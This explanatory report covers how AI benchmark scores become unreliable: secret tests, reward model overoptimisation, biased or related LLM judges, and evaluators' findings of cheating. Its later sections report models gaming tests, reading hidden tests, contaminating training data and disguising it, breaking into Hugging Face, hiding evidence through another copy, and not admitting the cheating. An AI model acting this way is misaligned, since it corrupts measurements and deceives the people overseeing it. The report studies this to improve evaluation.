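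Using several accounts also weakens the protection, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of to each team, which avoids this problem.

In another version of the Ladder, the margin is calculated from how much two submissions' results differ question by question. If a new model and the previous best disagree on 50 of 500 tasks, the margin is about 1.4 points. In a trial on 1,785 real Kaggle submissions, this version produced nearly the same top ten as Kaggle's own scoring. However, small but real improvements go unreported. The Ladder might have withheld the seven SWE-bench Verified records of 2025 that were too small to distinguish from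 chance.

The algorithm may also explain why ImageNet and most Kaggle competitions showed so little overfitting. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last are following the same rule informally.

### What secrecy costs

The Ladder limits what scores reveal, but evaluators still have to keep the questions secret, so outsiders can't check them for mistakes. New questions often contain mistakes. When a second group of people solved the first 2,108 problems written for GSM1k, the answers disagreed on about a third of them, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those problems.

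OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. By then the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some flaws lower scores by rejecting correct programs, while others raise them by accepting incomplete ones, so nobody can correct the total without inspecting the tasks. Scale released a checked public set of 642 tasks in September 2026, according to Morph. Outsiders cannot similarly audit the commercial and held-out tasks, which may have the same flaws.

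Each use of a secret test also risks exposing it. Most leading models run only on servers that their developers control or rent, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, trusting that companies do not usually train on such data. They held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. If a model later did much better on the main set than on the extra problems, that would suggest a leak, though so few problems could reveal only a large one. Evaluators can avoid this risk with downloadable models by running them on their own computers.

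Readers also have to trust whoever holds the test to protect the questions, run every model under the same conditions and publish unwelcome results. Readers may not know who else has access to the questions. OpenAI, for example, had access to much of FrontierMath, an otherwise secret mathematics benchmark.

An evaluator can reduce this dependence by promising to publish the questions later. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95% on it. Once the questions are public, outsiders can check old results for errors, but the evaluator needs a new secret test for later models.

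## Held-out judges: checking an optimised model with a grader it was not tuned on

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so developers often train and select models with a reward model or an LLM judge. If a benchmark then uses the same judge, or a closely related one, the score partly measures how well the model has learned to produce the kinds of answers that judge scores highly. Keeping the questions secret or writing new ones won't reveal the problem, because the judge will still score the same kinds of answers highly. A held-out judge, which played no part in training or selecting the model, might reveal it.

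### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimises hard against an imperfect judge. Asking people to grade every version of a model would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these choices, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time. The optimisation used only the proxy's scores, so the gold model could serve as the held-out judge.

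The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself in small steps, so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

To measure how far the model had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence. Take the answers that the optimised model gives, and ask how many times more likely each has become than it was originally. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n selection it is

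KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

although *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats this as an upper bound. Gao and colleagues define the distance d as √KL. They found that the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data. With 1,000 candidate answers, KL is 5.91 and d is 2.43. The paper gives α and β only in graphs, so the gains below use illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

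| Candidate answers | KL | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) In this example, a developer who went from 147 candidates to 60,000 would lose a third of the gain while the proxy score rose steadily.

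The best-of-n formula has good support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported, and it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. However, a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

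### Why the proxy score rises while the gold score falls

Part of the explanation is the same luck that helps the best of many variants. This luck makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't explain a fall in the gold score.

The fall happens only if the proxy's errors grow as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It will keep rewarding length beyond the point where length helps, and optimisation will push the model towards those overlong answers, which the proxy was not trained to judge. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the fall, though they did not test it separately.

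One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidate answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an irrelevant description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A gold model can therefore be wrong too. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, not any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

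A peak followed by a fall is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selecting with it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy overrates the particular answers that optimisation produces.

### The same pattern with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They asked how much more a developer could gain by training the proxy on more comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, they prove that

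gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good.

In their experiments, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with √log M as M went from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but log M fitted almost as well as √log M. With either fit, a developer can't cheaply buy enough preference data to make a proxy safe to optimise without limit.

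Choosing a more accurate judge may not solve the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained LLM judges to compare stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with a judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from a separate gold judge. In another test, training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better writing model than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

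The gold judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may simply have had the same preferences as the winners. When another Qwen3 judge compared the stories, the apparently better method won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it could also easily miss repetition across a model's stories. In one high-scoring model, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

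Two studies of medical answers tested judges that use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, the researchers counted those that all three panel members rejected.

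| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the problem. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

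Even the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A held-out judge that applies the training rubric is therefore only partly independent, because it misses whatever the rubric omits. No people compared the answers, and patients or doctors might mind the extra length less than the panel did.

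*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result in clinical consultations. After training, coverage of the required points rose by 5 points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its original level. Judges from two other model families preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a loss, but a smaller one, so a related judge can understate the damage.

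*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why evaluators should grade a model repeatedly during training instead of once at the end. If a judge always scores too high by the same amount, its whole curve shifts up, but this can't make one judge's score rise while another's falls. A bias for or against a particular trait can. If training makes answers longer and the held-out judge penalises length, the two curves will separate even if readers like the new answers. The gap shows that the judges score the changes differently, but evaluators still have to find out which judge is right.

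### When a judge grades its own answers

The simplest failure of independence is a judge that favours its own answers. Early studies found that judges often voted for their own answer when another model's was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that these votes could be guesses rather than favouritism, because a judge that got a question wrong may lack the knowledge to identify the right answer.

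To test this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much the vote changed. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias varied widely by model. On AlpacaEval questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B was 22.9 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answer than another model's, while the smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no such preference.

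Later results are also mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after allowing for quality. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the models' names is a weak safeguard.

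A judge may also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four, without grading their own output. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes strong models look biased. This method gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi, a weaker family from the Chinese company 01.AI, about zero. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both Qwen and Yi had a bias of 7.6 points.

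The average across the four families was 6.7 points. Between two otherwise equal models, a rise in win rate from 50% to 56.7% equals about 47 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on its leaderboard in November 2026. The judges date from 2024, so current ones may differ. Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as other text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

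### Preference leakage

A judge can be related to another company's model if that company trained the model on the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

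The preference leakage score compares two judges. For each judge, it takes the win rate the judge gives its own student, subtracts the average win rate the two judges give that student, and divides the result by that average. The score is the average of the two judges' results. Suppose each judge gives its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gives that student 38%. The average is 50%, the excess is 12 points, and the score is 24%.

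The table gives the scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini writing the training data.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model that had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only chose between the student's answers | 5.2% |

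The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and no share was small enough to be clearly safe. The judges could not recognise their students' answers better than chance, so asking a judge to identify the author would not help. A simple classifier, however, told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students had apparently picked up their teachers' style, and the judges rewarded it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

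Two judges with different standards of good writing would also produce a positive score, even if neither was wrong. Li and colleagues therefore checked GPT-4 on pairs that people had already labelled, each with one answer from a model trained on GPT-4's output or a close relative. GPT-4's error rate in favour of those models was 17.8 percentage points higher than its error rate against them. Telling it to avoid the bias made no difference, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

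The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero, which could mean either that there was no leakage or that the two judges rated both students' styles equally highly. In the second case, neither judge would be much use as an independent check on a model trained with the other. Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee independence, especially since most developers don't disclose which models generated their training data.

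### How well panels and single judges match people

An evaluator who wants more independence can use a judge from another model family, combine several judges in a panel, or recruit new human raters. Judges' agreement with human verdicts varies widely from test to test.

| Judge | Human verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of four open-weight families (Awuni and colleagues) | Two researchers, on the 266 pairs where they agreed | 57.1% |
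| Gold story judge (Raychev and colleagues) | Reddit votes on stories | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each alone (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Medical and science graders, one criterion at a time | 79.4–81.3 out of 100 |

These figures do not rank the judges, because the tasks differ. The first test allowed ties, so always giving the most common verdict would have scored 42.1%. The last figure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and those it misses. Even the two researchers in the first test agreed with each other on only 66.5% of the original 400 pairs. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their judges' scores are within the range of agreement between human graders, so more human grading of the same kind might not be much more consistent.

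Combining judges into a panel improves accuracy only a little. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested judges on 16,038 votes from Arena. Excluding ties, the best single judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the voters 67.7% of the time, and an ensemble of judges agreed 68.6% of the time. If three judges were each right 67.7% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. Judges trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes. Part of the shortfall also comes from votes that are careless or a matter of taste, which no panel could predict.

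The choice of panel members also affects the result. In Awuni and colleagues' data, replacing a panel balanced across families with one of a different make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect, changing the judges' chosen winner in 55.4% of pairs. Evaluators should therefore run every comparison in both orders, whatever the panel.

### Testing judges by what they train

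Agreement with past votes doesn't show how a judge will grade a model that has been optimised. Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that checks reward models against the results of actual training. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They then put the nine copies on Arena for six days in September 2024, along with some models that had not been trained this way, and collected 12,190 votes.

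The trained copies scored between 1172 and 1216 points, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, although all nine were popular or high-scoring on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the trained copies' scores. The best predictor was accuracy on individual human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole language models had almost no predictive value, even though benchmark operators often cite that kind of figure to validate a judge. A reward model's score in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average score, perhaps because training exploits any weakness.

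The correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. Arena's voters also supplied both the test data and the final scores, so a reward model that favoured long, confident answers, as those voters do, would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled Arena scores instead, the correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly, while those based on verifiably correct answers did not change.

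The benchmark tests which reward models are good to train with, whereas a held-out judge needs to detect when a model has learned to exploit a different reward model. To test that directly, researchers would need to collect human verdicts on answers from before, during and after heavy optimisation, and check which judges detected the decline in quality. The validation tests described here mostly use ordinary answers, on which a judge is least likely to fail.

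### Secret and rotated judges

An evaluator could also keep the judge's identity secret and replace the judge regularly. None of these studies tests this, but in principle secrecy stops a developer from training directly against the judge or searching for a fixed text that fools it, like the null model's. But a developer who submits many versions and sees each score can still learn which kinds of answers the judge scores highly.

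The Ladder algorithm would protect a judge less well than it protects secret questions, because it withholds only small gains that may be due to chance. If a judge favours long answers, longer answers will reliably raise a model's score on any set of questions, and the gain will pass the algorithm's threshold. Developers can tune a model to a judge even when they cannot run that judge privately, as Meta did when it tuned a version of Llama 4 to Arena's voters.

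Replacing the judge should help, because a model tuned to one judge's quirks has to start again with the next. Gao and colleagues analysed a related case, in which a developer collects fresh human feedback and retrains the proxy k times at equal distances. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

Four rounds would thus add about 1.4 × β × d. Fresh feedback reduces the loss from unusual answers, but not the loss from selecting on noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and it would apply to a rotated benchmark judge only if the new judge had different weaknesses from the old one.

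Rotating judges also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, since two judges' ratings are not on the same scale. To keep scores comparable, the evaluator would have to save every model's answers and have each new judge regrade them. Keeping a judge secret prevents outsiders from repeating the grading, measuring the judge's biases or checking whether it is related to one of the models it grades. The evaluator could publish each judge's name, instructions and verdicts once it is no longer in use, much as the GSM1k paper promised to release its questions.

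New human raters have no direct family connection to any model, and Frick and colleagues note that new Arena votes can be collected at any time. But new voters drawn from the same public will probably share the old voters' tastes and miss the same confidently stated errors. For questions where accuracy matters, an expert with enough time to check the answer would be a better held-out judge, but also the most expensive kind.

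## Evaluators' reports of models exploiting the scoring

A model can learn to game a benchmark even if its developer never intended it to. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely when the grader scores it highly. If a shortcut passes the tests for a coding task, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to *Background*, a 2025 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers have begun to run into reward hacking as they use more reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

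AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives a simple example. A model is given a few plants labelled toxic or safe and has to write a rule that explains the labels. The intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic, but a model can also satisfy a basic checker by listing each plant with its label, which explains nothing. The evaluators detect this by renaming the plants and checking again, since the list then fails but the intended rule still works.

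The problem is worst in tests of agents, which are models that run programs and search the web over many steps. An agent may be able to get access to the answers or interfere with the scoring without its developer knowing.

### How often evaluators find cheating

Hamin and Edelman work at CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the result is no longer valid. This applies even if the model broke no explicit rule and didn't understand that it was doing something wrong, since, NIST argues, only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement.

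CAISI used an AI tool to search records of its past evaluations, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
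| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These averages combine models with very different rates. OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five cases in the third row, or 1% of its 498 tasks. The rate on CVE-Bench is high partly because CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common, according to CAISI. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer instead of solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested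 by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

Web access can have a larger effect on tests of knowledge. NIST cites Scale AI's finding that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. NIST does not specify whether this figure covers all the questions or only those whose answers the models had found. If it covers only those, the effect on a whole benchmark would be much smaller.

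New questions don't prevent this kind of cheating, because the model finds the answer during the test, not in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can benefit even without finding the answer. Search results may reveal which benchmark a question comes from, or a page may give context that narrows the possible answers.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

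In most of CAISI's tests, cheating was too rare to change a score much. It made a much larger difference in the June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. A time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

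METR detected a higher rate of cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
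| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these results a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software work, and it gives a result far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper limit of that interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

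The usual method's estimate of 11.3 hours could also be wrong in either direction. It may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. But any cheating that METR missed counted as success, which pushes the estimate up. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours taken at face value would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. This approach is reasonable but less reliable than a direct test, since a model that exploits one scoring program may exploit others. In its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

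OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and had not changed its conclusions as a result.

METR's assessments of later models draw on other kinds of evidence. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. Later that month, METR published a broader update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

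METR has also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure but don't stop a model from cheating. In one of the open-ended tasks, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. This leaves no scoring program to exploit, but it takes expert time.

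### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Cheating is hard to count on an ordinary benchmark because a model may have passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. One version included a test that required a wrong result, and the other included two tests that required incompatible results. The researchers told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were faulty. Any pass therefore meant that the model had ignored these instructions.

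GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified when one test was wrong, and 54% when two tests conflicted. On shorter programming problems with one wrong test, it passed 2.9%.

By contrast, CAISI found no case of GPT-5 gaming the tests on 498 ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks. CAISI's tool may have missed some cases, but the conditions also differed. Zhong and colleagues let the models read and edit the tests, which no honest solution could pass. The 76% figure therefore shows what GPT-5 does when only cheating works and can't be used to estimate how much of an ordinary score is false. It may be a better guide to how GPT-5 behaves on faulty benchmarks, such as the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests required a name that the task description didn't give.

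Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems with conflicting tests, and o3's from above 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, but adding an option to hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Two evaluators could therefore measure very different cheating rates for the same model just by wording the task differently.

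### An audit of ten scoring systems

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested benchmarks rather than models. They built BenchJack, an AI agent that inspects a benchmark's code for eight kinds of weakness, then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and reported 219 separate flaws. The most damaging flaws occurred when the scoring program shared an environment with the agent or trusted output that the agent could alter. One such flaw can make every task in a benchmark exploitable.

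Like the null model that fooled LLM judges, BenchJack's exploits show that a high score is possible without any ability. They don't show that published scores came from cheating, because BenchJack had instructions to look for exploits and could study the whole scoring system first. Wang and colleagues cite one published score that did involve cheating, the 81.4% on SWE-bench reported by the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1. About a quarter of the model's correct answers copied existing fixes from the project's history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

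Repairing the benchmarks blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought it below 10% on these four and to zero on two of them, although BenchJack may have missed some exploits. The other benchmarks need a redesign that separates the agent from the scoring.

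### Agents that train a model for a benchmark

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the job of a developer optimising for a metric. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor, with internet access, to raise a small base model's score on a target benchmark. The rules allowed almost any data or training method but prohibited training on the test questions, altering the scoring or submitting a different model.

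The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official assistant versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected form. When Rank and colleagues put a few examples in the prompt and removed the chat formatting, the untrained models scored 18.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the agent's.

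Agents did best on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of issuing commands to other software, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. Google had to prepare its version for many other uses, so the higher score doesn't make the agent's version a better general assistant. Newer agents have raised the averages too. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol raised one base model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%.

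An LLM judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, involving five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The agents' methods varied:

- training directly on the test set
- copying test questions into the training data and labelling them as synthetic
- using a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test
- studying the test's questions or the model's mistakes on them, then writing training examples to match.

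The last method resembles what human developers do when they choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. An agent that wrote general practice material after seeing a weak score would be training on the test task, but one that worked from particular test questions would be contaminating the data. Cases between these two are hard to classify.

Flagged runs received the base model's score, so detected violations did not raise the published averages. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have missed some violations or flagged runs that had none.

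They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, because the top agent had the most flags. Their results support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags. AISI found no clear trend with capability. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating probably depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable the model is.

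### Prevention and detection

Evaluators can remove many opportunities to cheat before a test begins. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends limiting internet access, deleting files that reveal the solution, and preventing agents from changing anything used in scoring. Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers and recommend trying to break the scoring program before release.

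These precautions can also make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, though agents most often used the internet legitimately, to install software. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but scores on the original, solvable tasks fell too. Making the tests read-only restored those scores but stopped only some forms of cheating.

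Isolation can also fail. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test and found test answers there, according to Axios' *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*.

Evaluators therefore also need to review what the models did. CAISI found that AI reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution and examples of what to look for. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewers. If the review confirms that a model broke the rules, the evaluator can discard the run or mark it as a failure. That choice can change the result as much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

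Automatic review still misses a lot of cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the shorter problems, but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a false explanation that a change was needed to keep older software working. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks without cheating and another 20 by cheating. A monitor that catches 60% of the cheating would leave 8 false passes, for a score of 58% instead of 50%.

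Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the attempt.

### What cheating suggests about a model's intentions

A violation invalidates a score whatever its cause, but the cause helps predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Some violations look like mistakes. One PostTrainBench agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on data from a section labelled "train" that contained the test questions. In another run, the same agent acknowledged a ban on using a paid AI service to generate training data, then broke it hours later, probably after the rule had dropped out of its context window.

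The large effect of instructions in *ImpossibleBench* also suggests that models sometimes treat passing the tests as what they are being asked to do. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone.

Other cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying less obvious. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then do it anyway. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

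METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less of it, since training might have taught the model to avoid detection rather than behave well. METR says a normal pre-release test can't distinguish the two, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

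## What developers disclose about how a score was obtained

Readers can't tell whether a score was inflated by luck, extra attempts or cheating unless the developer or evaluator explains how they got it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published a separate estimate for each way of treating the runs in which the model cheated, but most published scores come with far less information.

### What a reader needs to know

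To interpret a score, a reader needs at least the following:

- The exact model version: a developer may test one version and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4.
- The prompt and tools: a model that can search the web or run code has an advantage over one that can't.
- The number of attempts, and how the developer combined them: a typical user gets one answer, not the best or most common of 64.
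- The computing effort: models usually score higher when they reason for longer, but the buyer has to pay for that reasoning.
- The judge: an LLM judge may favour models trained on its own writing.
- The number of variants tried: the best of many scores is partly luck.
- Access to the test: a developer that holds the questions can train on them, or use them to choose between versions.
- The treatment of runs that broke the rules: this choice moved METR's estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

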